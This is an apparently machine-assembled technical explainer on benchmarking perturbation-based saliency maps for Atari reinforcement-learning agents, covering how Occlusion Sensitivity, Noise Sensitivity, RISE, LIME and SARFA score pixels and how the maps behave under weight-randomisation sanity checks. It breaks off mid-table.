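# Benchmarking perturbation-based saliency maps for Atari agents against ground truth

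## What does a saliency map claim about an Atari agent?

A saliency map scores each pixel of a model's input by how much it mattered to the output. Researchers developed these maps to explain image classifiers and later applied them to deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network (the "agent") learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation to collect the most reward. What the network has learned is stored in numerical weights, which nobody can read as rules. After training, researchers lay a saliency map over the screen as a heatmap to try to find out what a decision depended on.

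Most of this work uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. The Arcade Learning Environment, a software platform that Bellemare and colleagues published in 2013, lets a program play these games by sending it screen images and rewards and receiving joystick moves. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reports that most experiments with saliency maps for agents used this platform. Anyone can form an opinion about what ought to matter in a frame of an Atari game, which makes explanations easier to illustrate but harder to check.

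### What the agent receives and what it puts out

The usual input is the last four frames, shrunk and converted to greyscale, which gives a block of 84 × 84 × 4 numbers. A single frame would not show which way a ball is moving. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) used this set-up for what was, to their knowledge, the first computational comparison of how faithful different saliency maps are to such agents. They trained four agents, on Ms. Pac-Man (which they shorten to Pac-Man), Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using the change in game score as the reward.

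The agents are deep Q-networks (DQNs). A DQN takes the stack of frames and outputs a Q-value for each action, which estimates the future reward if the agent takes that action now and then plays on as usual, with later rewards counting for less. The trained agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Training moves each Q-value towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation.

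An actor-critic agent has two outputs. The "actor" gives a probability for every action, and the "critic" gives the state value, an estimate of how much reward the agent can expect from its present situation onwards. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) used agents of this kind. They received only one frame of 80 × 80 pixels per step, and a recurrent memory (an LSTM layer) carried information over from earlier frames. Such an agent's decision depends on both the current screen and this memory, but a map of the current screen leaves out the memory.

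Huber and colleagues used a DQN design from 2015 because it is the most basic architecture and many later agents build on it. They chose the games so that two of the agents would play well (Breakout and Space Invaders) and two would play badly. Results on DQNs therefore describe an older kind of agent, and applying them to newer ones needs justification. Huber and colleagues justify this in part by arguing that findings that don't concern the alteration of images should still hold for any agent that picks from a fixed list of actions. They add that the methods would need changes for agents with continuous actions. Researchers still study DQNs, though. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) studied them on Atari games alongside agents from three other learning algorithms (A2C, PPO and QR-DQN).

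### One number for two quantities

The Q-value creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to explain a choice of action, because it depends on how good the situation is as well as on how good the action is. Suppose a Pac-Man agent can go left, right or up, with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0. The average is 1. Huber and colleagues estimate the advantage of an action, meaning what is specific to that action, as its Q-value minus the average Q-value over all actions:

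A(I, a) = q(I, a) − (sum of q(I, a′) over all actions a′) / (number of actions)

where I is the input and a the action. The advantages here are 1, 0 and −1. So the 2 for going left consists of 1 for the situation and 1 for the choice.

Now black out one part of the screen at a time. The numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

| Screen | Left | Right | Up | Average | Advantage of left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
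| Unaltered | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score display blacked out | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Dots on the left blacked out | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both alterations lower the Q-value of left from 2 to 0.5, so a map that records only this drop colours the score and the dots equally. But the agent goes right without the dots, while it still goes left if only the score is missing. The example is plausible. Huber and colleagues point out that the score in Pac-Man is a good indicator of the current state's value, although under the game's rules a player doesn't need it to choose the next move.

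Subtracting a plain average is a convention. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) gives the textbook definition, in which the advantage is the Q-value minus the state value, and the state value weights each action by how often the agent takes it. For an agent that always takes its best action, the state value in the example would be 2 and the advantages 0, −1 and −2. The gaps between the actions are the same under both definitions. With the plain average, however, the advantage of left rises from 1 to 2 if the Q-value of up falls from 0 to −3, even though the Q-values of left and right have not changed.

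Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a Q-network with one stream for the state value and another for the advantages of actions, and drew a saliency map for each. According to *Maximum Entropy Dueling Network Architecture in Atari Domain* (2021), the value map followed the road in the racing game Enduro, while the advantage map responded when a crash was imminent. Greydanus and colleagues also drew separate maps for actor and critic, and found that the two generally marked very different regions. An ordinary DQN has no such division, so whoever draws the map has to choose which quantity it describes.

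### Three families of methods

Gradient methods calculate how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Modified-propagation methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, pass the output back through the network layer by layer, using special rules to divide it among the neurons and finally the pixels. Perturbation methods alter part of the screen, for example by blacking out or blurring it, and record how much the output changes.

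Gradients and propagation rules require access to the inside of the network. A perturbation method only has to feed in the altered screen and compare the output numbers with the original ones, so it works on any kind of agent, including one whose network the investigator cannot open. The methods that Huber and colleagues compared do need those numbers, however, and knowing which action the agent took would not be enough. Each altered screen also requires another pass through the network, which adds computing time.

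Saliency maps are still a common way of explaining agents. Saulières counts 54 works that explain an agent's choice of action by the importance of features in its input, and 32 of them use saliency maps. Fifteen of those get the map from an attention mechanism, a component that makes the network weight some parts of the image more than others, while ten use perturbation and seven use gradients. The selection stops at papers from 2024, so these counts leave out the last two years. Cheng and colleagues treat feature-level explanation as one of four standard kinds, a scheme that *SPOTting the Future* (2026) adopts, but they think these methods often explain low-level features and not high-level decisions. Saulières also complains that only 55 of 238 papers in the field compare their explanations with those of another method.

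### Three claims that people read off a map

The Pong agent that Greydanus and colleagues trained beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. In a frame where the ball was approaching, the saliency map marked the agent's paddle and very little else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploits the game's deterministic behaviour, and had overfitted to this opponent.

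That conclusion combines three claims, which the map supports to very different degrees. The most modest claim is that blurring the area around the paddle changed the agent's action scores more than blurring other areas did, in this frame and with this kind of blur. The method measures this directly, so the claim is true unless the code has a bug.

Claiming that the agent relies on an object, here that it uses the paddle's position and ignores the ball, requires more evidence, because blurring changes pixels rather than objects in the game. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) stress in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that altering pixels leaves the underlying game state unchanged and produces images the game would never draw, for which the network's response may not be well defined. Greydanus and colleagues also blurred only the current frame, so the Pong agent could still use information about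 the ball from earlier frames, held in its memory. The map could therefore be dark at the ball even if the agent relied heavily on the ball.

A claim about strategy, such as "the agent executes a fixed routine that works against this opponent", goes further still. It concerns many consecutive frames and what would happen if the opponent behaved differently. Testing it requires changing the opponent, because no saliency map of the original game can show what would happen then.

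Atrey and colleagues write the whole chain as a formula in which a set of concepts is salient, therefore the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They then looked at how often researchers test this reasoning. In a pool of 90 papers, they found 46 claims, from 11 papers, that rested on saliency maps. All 46 treated the marked area as what the agent was focusing on, 40 also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and 3 came with further experimental evidence. The survey is several years old, and it examined how people used the maps, not whether their explanations were true. One popular explanation is that Breakout agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks, which people infer from the tunnel being highlighted on the map. When Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel, the saliency pattern did not reliably move with it.

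### Plausible and wrong

Even the modest claim about the output can mislead if the method measures the wrong thing, and a viewer may have no way of noticing. For example, Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded a strong expert agent's most probable move, and trained agents to copy the expert. Such an agent can play well using only the hints. When 31 students watched a Breakout agent of this kind without any saliency map, 67.7% said it mainly used the ball.

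Now imagine a method that put a bright spot on the ball and left the hint pixels dark. Most of those students would presumably have found the map sensible, and it would have been wrong about the agent. Plausibility is how reasonable a map looks to people. Fidelity is how well it matches what actually drives the agent's output. The imagined map is plausible and has low fidelity. A faithful map of the same agent would mark a few meaningless dots at the edge of the screen, which looks like a fault in the method to anyone who hasn't heard about the hints. (The maps that Greydanus and colleagues actually drew did mark the hint pixels.)

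Asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor test of whether it is correct. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that most explanations raise user satisfaction whatever their quality or correctness. Researchers can make a similar mistake earlier, when they set up a perturbation method. Huber and colleagues warn that adjusting settings such as patch size by hand until the maps look reasonable may produce maps that convince people without matching the agent's internal reasoning.

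### Why nobody has the correct map

The direct way to measure a saliency map's fidelity would be to compare it with the correct map, but normally no correct map is available. The builders of an agent choose its architecture and reward, but training determines which parts of the screen the network responds to. If the builders already knew which parts those were, they would have little use for a saliency map. Comparing different methods doesn't help much either, because methods that agree may share an error. Beylier and colleagues note that different methods can produce divergent maps, and they sensibly repeat their analyses with several methods to check robustness.

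Researchers get around this problem for image classifiers by adding an artificial feature to the pictures that the classifier must use to get every answer right, then checking whether the map highlights it. Huber and colleagues see two obstacles to doing the same with agents. First, an agent generates its own frames by playing, so there is no ready-made dataset to manipulate. Second, an agent doesn't classify pictures, so it is unclear how an added feature should affect its long-term decisions. A move may be aimed at a reward that comes much later and that nothing on the current screen indicates. The hint-pixel agents avoid these obstacles largely because they learned by copying an expert, which is closer to classification than to reinforcement learning.

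So researchers have turned to substitutes for ground truth. Some replace the network's learned weights with random ones and check that the map changes. Others start with a hidden screen, uncover its pixels in the order the map ranks them, and record how quickly the agent's output rises. Others plant features like the hint pixels, move objects within the game, or compare the map with where human players look or what experts consider important. A few projects instead use a system simple enough for the experimenters to work out the correct map themselves.

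## How do perturbation methods decide which pixels matter?

Every perturbation method alters parts of the screen and scores the altered pixels by how the agent's outputs change. Methods differ in how they alter the image, for example by painting a square black or blurring it, and in how they combine the changes in outputs into a single number (an agent with nine actions returns nine Q-values). A method's name usually refers to a particular combination of these two choices, but each can be changed separately. For instance, Huber and colleagues took a method that blurs circles and compares all Q-values. They made one variant that paints the circles black and another that compares only the Q-value of the chosen action. They note that making both changes would have produced an existing method, Occlusion Sensitivity, but with circles instead of squares.

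In the formulas below, I′ is an altered version of the screen I, S(λ) is the score of pixel λ, and q(I) is short for the Q-value q(I, a), where a is the action the map should explain, usually the one the agent chose.

### Altering one place at a time

Occlusion Sensitivity, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2014 for image classifiers, is the oldest and simplest of the methods. It slides an n × n square of a single colour across the screen. At each position the agent receives the altered screen, and every pixel under the square gets the score

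S(λ) = 1 − q(I′)

The 1 in the formula 1 − q(I′) presumably comes from classifiers, whose confidence cannot exceed 1. A Q-value of 50 gives −49, but this does no harm. As Huber and colleagues point out, the formula is equivalent after normalisation to q(I) − q(I′), the drop in the chosen action's Q-value, because the two differ by the same constant at every pixel. Huber and colleagues used black squares of 2 × 2 pixels. If the squares don't overlap, an 84 × 84 screen needs 42 × 42 = 1,764 altered versions for one map.

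A "pixel" here is a position in all four frames of the agent's input, so the square covers the same place in every frame. A fast ball is in a different place in each frame, so a 2 × 2 square may delete it from one frame and leave it visible in the other three.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, apply the same subtraction to whole objects and call the result an object saliency map. Their program finds the objects by template matching: it slides a small picture of, say, a ghost across the screen and measures the similarity at each position. It then paints over one object in the background colour and calculates

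w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

where s is the original screen and s_o the screen without the object. A positive w marks a "good" object, whose presence raised the Q-value, and a negative w marks a "bad" one. The cost grows with the number of objects rather than the number of pixels. Iyer and colleagues put it at 2k runs of the network for k objects, although k + 1 should be enough, since the original screen only has to go through once. The drawback is that somebody has to supply the templates. If an agent relies on something that nobody made a template for, such as the hint pixels described earlier, an object saliency map cannot show it.

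Noise Sensitivity is Huber and colleagues' name for the method of Greydanus and colleagues. Despite the name, it involves no random noise. It blurs the area around one pixel (i, j) by mixing the frame with a blurred copy of itself:

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

A is the blurred copy, M is a mask with values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The altered frame shows the blurred copy where M is near 1 and the original where M is near 0. The mask is a bell-shaped two-dimensional Gaussian centred on (i, j), with a variance of 25, or a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The altered region has no sharp border because the mask falls off gradually. If the mask peaks at 1, the blurred copy makes up about 61% of the picture five pixels from the centre and 14% ten pixels away.

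The blurred copy has its own width parameter, σ = 3. The notation suggests a standard deviation of 3 pixels, but Greydanus and colleagues call the 3 a variance in an earlier workshop version of the paper, which would make the standard deviation about 1.7 pixels. Anyone who reimplements the method from the text has to choose between the two.

The score is half the squared distance between the agent's outputs before and after:

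S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

The score is half the sum of the squared changes in the outputs. For an actor-critic agent, π(I) is the list of logits, the raw numbers the actor converts into action probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues found that logits gave sharper maps than the probabilities. They draw the critic's map with the same formula applied to the state value, ½ (V(I) − V(I′))². To save time, they blur only around every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 16 × 16 = 256 altered frames for their 80 × 80 screen, and then enlarge the coarse map to full size.

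They also justify the method by comparing it with gradients. The change in outputs approximates how strongly the outputs respond when the screen moves slightly towards its locally blurred version. An ordinary gradient can point towards images that look like nothing in particular, whereas people can see and understand a blur. Greydanus and colleagues hypothesise that this is why their maps are easier to interpret, but it gives no reason to think the maps are more faithful.

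For DQNs, Huber and colleagues replace the logits with the list of Q-values, which changes what the score measures, as the worked example below shows. They blur circles with a radius of 3 pixels and move the centre 3 pixels at a time.

### Altering many places at once

RISE (randomised input sampling for explanation) hides a random selection of regions each time. It generates N small grids of n × n cells, sets each cell to 1 or 0 at random, and enlarges the grids to the size of the screen, with smooth transitions between the cells. Multiplying the screen by such a mask M_i leaves it unchanged where the mask is 1 and blackens it where the mask is 0. The score of a pixel is

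S(λ) = 1/(p·N) × Σ q(I ⊙ M_i) · M_i(λ)

where p is the probability that a cell is 1. On average a pixel is visible in p·N of the masks, so the formula amounts to the average Q-value over the masks that leave this pixel visible.

Huber and colleagues define p as the probability of a 1 when they explain the method, but as the probability that a pixel is occluded when they list their settings. According to the documentation of XAITK, a software toolkit whose RISE code comes from the method's inventors, values near 1 mark unperturbed areas, which fits the formula. The inconsistency doesn't affect the final comparison, because Huber and colleagues settled on p = 0.5 (with 1,000 masks made from 8 × 8 grids), where both descriptions are true.

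LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also hides random combinations, but of regions that follow the picture. A segmentation algorithm first divides the screen into superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels with a similar look. The program then creates N altered screens, each with a different selection of superpixels set to 0, and runs the agent on all of them. Finally it fits a simple model, usually a linear regression, that predicts the agent's output from which superpixels are present:

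q(I_z) ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here z_k is 1 if superpixel k is visible and 0 if not, and I_z is the corresponding altered screen. Screens that are more like the original count more in the fit. The weight w_k becomes the score of every pixel in superpixel k.

LIME's segmentation determines which shapes can appear on the saliency map. One of Huber and colleagues' three LIME variants uses the SLIC algorithm to divide an 84 × 84 screen into 200 segments, averaging about 35 pixels each. A ball of two or three pixels gets its own score only if SLIC separates it from its surroundings.

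Hiding several things at once can reveal influences that hiding them one at a time misses. In an invented example, the Q-value of going left is 2 as long as at least one of two dots on the left is visible, and 0 if both are hidden. Occlusion Sensitivity hides one dot at a time, so the Q-value stays at 2 and both dots score 0. The four combinations of visible and hidden dots give outputs of 2, 2, 2 and 0. By the RISE formula, each dot then scores (2 + 2)/(0.5 × 4) = 2, while a piece of wall that has no influence scores 1.5, the average output. A linear regression that weights the four combinations equally gives each dot a weight of 1 and the wall 0. Both methods rank the dots above the wall, though neither describes the Q-value perfectly. For example, the regression predicts 2.5 for the full screen, where the true value is 2.

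In *Explain Your Move*, Gupta, Puri and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that SARFA, their own scoring rule, has this weakness. It estimates the importance of each feature separately, and they warn that ignoring dependencies between features may lead to incorrect maps. RISE and LIME have an advantage here, but they produce stranger screens. At p = 0.5, about half the picture is missing, which is unlike anything the agent saw in training.

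### Three ways to score the same change

To see what the scoring rule contributes, hold the alteration fixed and look only at the numbers. An agent has three actions with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0. It takes the first action, and the map should explain why. Removing one of three regions of the screen changes the Q-values as follows:

| Region removed | New Q-values | Drop in the chosen Q-value | Half the squared distance | SARFA |
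| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| C | 2, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |

Occlusion Sensitivity and object saliency use the drop, Noise Sensitivity uses half the squared distance, and SARFA has a formula that combines several steps.

Removing region A lowers the value of every action by 1, so the agent still prefers the first action by the same margin. Region A is like the score display in the Pac-Man example. Removing region B lowers only the chosen action's value, making it equal to the second action's. The chosen action's value drops by the same amount in both cases, so the drop doesn't distinguish them. Removing region C raises the third action's value but leaves the chosen action's value unchanged, so the drop is zero even though the region affects the agent's values.

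Half the squared distance puts A far ahead, because it adds up the changes in all three actions. It scores B and C the same, because nothing in the formula indicates which action needs explaining. One can split this score exactly into two parts. Let n be the number of actions and m the average change in the Q-values. Then

½ Σ(change)² = ½ n m² + ½ Σ(change − m)²

If the state value is a plain average of the Q-values, the first part comes from the change in state value and the second from the changes in the advantages. Region A scores 1.5 from the first part and 0 from the second, while regions B and C each score 0.17 from the first and 0.33 from the second. For a given change in state value, the first part also grows with the number of actions. For an agent with nine actions, a uniform loss of 1 scores 4.5, while a loss of 1 in a single action still scores 0.5.

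That is why replacing logits with Q-values matters. Greydanus and colleagues could show the state value separately, in the critic's map. A DQN's Q-values include the state value, so it can easily dominate a map computed from them with the same formula.

The simplest fix would be to record the drop in the chosen action's advantage, which gives the three regions scores of 0, 0.67 and 0.33. SARFA ranks them in the same order through a longer calculation.

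### SARFA: specificity and relevance

SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) grew out of an attempt to understand the moves of AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. In *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*, a non-technical account of their work, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020) say that existing methods missed important pieces or highlighted irrelevant ones.

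Gupta and colleagues illustrate the idea with a position in which the chess engine Stockfish moves White's bishop to the square b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen and is protected by a white knight. Removing the knight makes this move fail but leaves the other moves with most of their value, so the knight is specific to the move. Removing White's queen worsens White's prospects whatever the move, but the bishop move remains about as good as before compared with the others, so the queen is not specific to it. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move, to b4, more attractive. The move to b6 then looks worse by comparison, but its own value has not changed, so they call the pawn irrelevant to it.

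The formula is meant to give the knight a high score and the queen and pawn low ones. It starts by converting the Q-values into positive shares that add up to 1, with a function called softmax:

P(I, a) = exp(q(I, a)) / Σ exp(q(I, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′. Adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves the shares unchanged, so a mere change in state value drops out at this step. Specificity is the fall in the chosen action's share:

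Δp = P(I, chosen) − P(I′, chosen)

In the three-region example the chosen action's share starts at 0.665. It stays there without A, falls to 0.422 without B and to 0.576 without C, which makes Δp 0, 0.243 and 0.089. (Huber and colleagues also tried Occlusion Sensitivity with a softmax step, which turns its score into Δp, though they didn't keep this setting.)

Relevance concerns the other actions. Leave out the chosen one and apply softmax to the rest, which gives a second set of shares, P_rem. Then measure how much the alteration changed these shares with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two sets of shares P and R is Σ P·ln(P/R). It is 0 if the sets are identical and has no upper limit. Gupta and colleagues convert it into a similarity between 0 and 1:

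K = 1 / (1 + KL)

Without A or B, the values of the two remaining actions still differ by 1, as in the original, so the KL divergence is 0 and K is 1. Without C, their shares change from 0.731 and 0.269 to 0.5 each, so the divergence is 0.120 and K is 0.893.

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

An ordinary average would give region A a score of 0.5, because K is 1 there even though removing A does not affect the choice. The harmonic mean is 0 whenever Δp is 0 and stays low if either quantity is low. Gupta and colleagues also tried the average, the geometric mean and the minimum, and kept the harmonic mean because it agreed best with the pieces that chess experts had marked.

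For region C this gives 0.162. Ignoring relevance by setting K to 1 would give 0.164, so the KL term hardly contributes, and C scores lower than B almost entirely because Δp is smaller.

The term can fail more seriously when removing a region changes only the other actions' Q-values. Suppose removing region D leaves the chosen action's Q-value at 2 but raises the other two by 1, to 2 and 1. These are region B's values plus 1, and since softmax ignores a constant added to every value, D gets the same score as B, 0.39. The KL divergence is 0 because the other two Q-values rose by the same amount. If removing region E instead raises only the third action's Q-value, from 0 to 3, then Δp is 0.42, K is 0.55, and E scores 0.48, which is more than B. By Gupta and colleagues' verbal definition, both D and E should score low, like the black pawn.

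Whether this is a fault depends on what the map should explain. Without region E the agent would take the third action, so E can reasonably be called a reason for choosing the first. If so, the formula measures what makes the agent prefer one action to the others, and it does not reliably filter out features that affect the choice only through those other actions.

### What the formula leaves open

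The two papers disagree about the order of the arguments in the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. Gupta and colleagues write it with the altered shares first and the original ones second, and Huber and colleagues the other way round. For region C the divergence is 0.120 in one order and 0.111 in the other, and the score is 0.162 either way. The gap can be larger. If the other actions' shares change from 0.999 and 0.001 to 0.5 each while Δp is 0.3, Gupta and colleagues' order gives a score of 0.28 and the reverse order gives 0.40. Their order penalises an alteration more heavily when it makes a previously hopeless alternative attractive. That suits the pawn example, since it is roughly what removing the pawn does. (The printed formulas do not guarantee that either group's program used the order on the page.)

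Neither paper gives a rule for a negative Δp, although the case must be common. If the agent goes left despite a ghost there, removing the ghost makes left more attractive and might change the Q-values from (2, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 0). The chosen action's share rises, so Δp is −0.18 and the formula gives −0.43. Gupta and colleagues say that all scores lie between 0 and 1, so something other than the printed formula has to handle such cases. With Δp = −0.5, the formula also divides by zero when K = 0.5 and gives +4 when K = 0.4.

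An implementation could set these scores to 0 to stay within the stated range, but the map would then leave out every feature that counted against the chosen action. Object saliency keeps such features as negative values. Noise Sensitivity also includes them, but it squares the changes and so loses their sign. Because the equations don't specify how to handle these scores, a reimplementation based only on the paper may draw different maps from the code that Gupta and colleagues released.

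Softmax also depends on the scale of the Q-values. If removing a region lowers them from (2, 1, 0) to (1.5, 1, 0), the chosen action's lead halves and SARFA gives the region a score of 0.21. If the Q-values are ten times as large and fall from (20, 10, 0) to (15, 10, 0), the lead also halves, but the score is 0.013. Huber and colleagues saw even larger differences in scale in Pac-Man, where Q-values were around 1 in some states and around 50 in others.

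The problem is milder for the Atari agents on which Gupta and colleagues tested SARFA. They reused the actor-critic agents of Greydanus and colleagues, which have no Q-values. If the logits are used instead, softmax gives the probabilities with which the agent acts, so Δp measures a real change in behaviour. A DQN, by contrast, acts the same whether softmax assigns its best action 0.51 or 0.99.

### One action or the whole policy?

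Gupta and colleagues argue that a map explaining an action should show what is specific to that action. In their chess example, almost any strong piece affects how good White's position is. A rule based on the position's value therefore marks the queen in nearly every explanation, and a reader learns little about the move. They also report that the rule of Greydanus and colleagues highlighted almost all the stones in a position from the board game Go.

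An all-actions score, such as half the squared distance, is also the same whichever action it is supposed to explain. With SARFA, Gupta and colleagues drew separate maps for the three best moves in a chess position. Of these, only the map for a queen move marked a pawn that the queen would protect from its new square.

But Greydanus and colleagues wanted to know how much the policy, the agent's whole rule for choosing actions, changes if information from a region disappears. For that purpose, counting region C is right, since the agent evidently uses it to judge the third action. An agent that picks actions at random according to its probabilities will sometimes take the third action, and removing C would change how often. Even for an agent that always takes its best action, the third one may be best a few frames later.

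The broader score is also useful for checking whether an agent uses information it should not, such as hint pixels. These pixels could affect any of the agent's outputs, and a map restricted to the chosen action could miss their effect on the others.

Answering "why left and not right?" requires an action-specific score, while answering "what on this screen does the agent use?" requires one that covers all actions. Neither score needs to include the state value. For a DQN, the second part of the split above, ½ Σ(change − m)², would cover all actions without the state value, and the first part could go on a separate map. Maps of the plain drop in the Q-value are harder to defend as explanations of a choice, but they do give some information about how good the agent considers its situation and chosen action together.

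### What black, grey and blurred patches do

A score always compares the original screen with a particular replacement, so an object's importance can vary greatly depending on the replacement.

Black resembles the background in most Atari games, so Huber and colleagues describe covering features with black as "deleting" them. A black square over a ghost on a black background leaves a screen without a ghost. The same square on empty background changes nothing, so empty areas correctly score 0. The deletion is less clean if the square covers only part of an object, which then appears with a piece missing, or if the background is lighter, where the square adds a new dark shape. RISE and LIME also replace pixels with black, though the smooth edges of RISE's masks only dim some of them.

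A grey square adds something to a dark screen. Greydanus and colleagues object to constant colours in general because such colours introduce colour and edges that were not there before. Their example is a grey square that might make a classifier more confident that it sees an elephant. In a dark corridor, a grey square could resemble a wall or an enemy. The agent's Q-values may then change because of the square, and the map would mark a place where there was nothing for the agent to rely on. Huber and colleagues nevertheless tested both grey and black squares for Occlusion Sensitivity.

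Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours. Greydanus and colleagues describe this as adding uncertainty about an object's position rather than removing the object. In Pong, for example, it makes the agent less certain of where the ball is. How far this description holds depends on the object's size. With a blur width of 3 pixels, a single bright pixel on a black background keeps less than 2% of its brightness at its original position, and the rest forms a faint halo around it, so blurring a tiny ball comes close to deleting it. A solid block 20 pixels wide stays almost fully bright in the middle, and only its edges soften. Blur may therefore understate the importance of large, even areas such as the brick wall in Breakout. It has no effect on an area of uniform colour, and it creates no hard edges.

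The scoring rule cannot correct for the effects of how the input is altered, and SARFA doesn't prescribe an alteration. Gupta and colleagues removed pieces in chess and Go and blurred Atari screens using the method of Greydanus and colleagues, while Huber and colleagues used black circles with a radius of 2 pixels for their main comparison. Two SARFA maps may therefore be based on quite different alterations of the screen.

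Removal can also produce situations that the rules do not allow. Gupta and colleagues do not remove the king in chess for this reason, but in Pong the method can remove the agent's own paddle, and the resulting Q-values describe a game without a player. They also note that removing information cannot reveal that an absence mattered. A free line of squares may be the whole reason for a chess move, and an empty corridor may be the reason Pac-Man turns into it. They propose adding pieces to empty squares in future work. A grey patch does add something to an empty corridor on an Atari screen, but the patch is not an object from the game, so the agent's reaction to it is hard to interpret.

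## Do the maps change when the agent's learned weights are erased?

If replacing an agent's learned weights with random numbers leaves a saliency map unchanged, the map contains no information about what the agent learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a test for image classifiers called the parameter-randomisation check.

They had reason to suspect that some maps would fail. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model, but its output looked strikingly like several popular saliency maps. One of their tests used a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost indistinguishable maps for the trained network and a copy with random weights.

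### How the check works

Experimenters draw the map for the trained network, then replace the output layer's weights with random numbers, redraw the map for the same picture, and measure how similar the two maps are. Next they randomise the layer below as well, and continue downwards until no learned weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomisation. They also randomised single layers while leaving all others as trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

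If the map depends on the weights, the similarity should fall. Three measures of similarity recur in this work. Spearman correlation ranks the pixels of each map by score and correlates the ranks, so 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the maps A and B window by window:

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is the mean score in the window, σ² is the variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The third measure is the Pearson correlation between the two maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each small cell of a map. This measure depends much more on outlines than on the brightness of the areas inside them.

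Whether a saliency map appears to change can depend on whether the comparison keeps the signs of its scores. Adebayo and colleagues found that integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, still showed the outline of a bird after they had randomised several blocks of the network. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored signs, but with signs it fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

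### Five layers, four games

Huber and colleagues applied cascading randomisation to 1,000 states from each of their four games. Their network has two fully connected layers on top of three convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the picture. The check therefore takes five steps, one per layer. Each method produces six maps per state, one before randomisation and one after each step, or 24,000 in all.

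As far as they knew, nobody had used such checks to compare different perturbation methods for any kind of model. Adebayo and colleagues had already included one perturbation method in their appendix, so the comparison is the new part.

Huber and colleagues corrected for maps that differ only in sign. They compared the original map with each new map and with the new map multiplied by −1, and kept the higher similarity. This is milder than taking absolute values, because it ignores only the overall sign of the map, not the sign of each pixel.

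As a baseline for low similarity, Huber and colleagues also compared 100 pairs of random maps, which averaged below 0.04 on all three measures. These maps consisted of independent pixels, whereas real saliency maps are much coarser. For unrelated maps with N independent values, the absolute Spearman correlation averages about 0.8/√N. That gives 0.01 for 84 × 84 pixels, close to what they measured, but roughly 0.06 for LIME with 200 superpixels and 0.1 for RISE with an 8 × 8 grid. A similarity of 0.1 would therefore be notable for a fine-grained map but not for RISE.

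Most of the methods passed this test. Huber and colleagues report that they generally depend on the weights about as much as the best gradient and modified-propagation methods in earlier studies. The exceptions were Noise Sensitivity, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, and LIME, whose maps kept a very high HOG similarity to the original maps.

### Why Noise Sensitivity hardly changed

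Noise Sensitivity and Occlusion Sensitivity are similar in principle, so the difference between their results was puzzling. Huber and colleagues looked for the cause using the two variants of Noise Sensitivity described earlier. Replacing the blur with black hardly affected the result. Keeping the blur but scoring only the chosen action, using Occlusion Sensitivity's formula, made the maps depend far more on the output layer.

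They think the original formula measures a general increase in entropy (roughly, disorder) in the output layer because it takes all actions into account. They also see the result as the first computational evidence supporting Puri and colleagues, the developers of SARFA, who criticised these maps for taking all actions into account.

A short calculation, which is not in their paper, suggests a more specific mechanism. Call the activations of the last hidden layer the agent's features. Blurring one region changes them by a list of numbers d, and the output layer multiplies this list by its weight matrix W, so the Q-values change by Wd. Now make the entries of W random and independent, with mean 0 and variance σ². The change for one action is the sum of each weight times the corresponding entry of d. When this sum is squared and averaged over random draws of W, the cross terms vanish and σ²‖d‖²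 remains. For n actions,

E[½ ‖Wd‖²] = ½ n σ² ‖d‖²

The expected score depends only on the length of d, which the random output layer doesn't affect. So the map tends to stay bright wherever blurring changes the features a lot. For the chosen action alone, the expected signed change is 0 everywhere.

Suppose an agent has two features and three actions, and each random weight is either 1 or −1:

| Region blurred | Change in the two features | Half the squared distance, for any such weights | Drop in the chosen Q-value, weights (1, −1) | Drop in the chosen Q-value, weights (−1, −1) |
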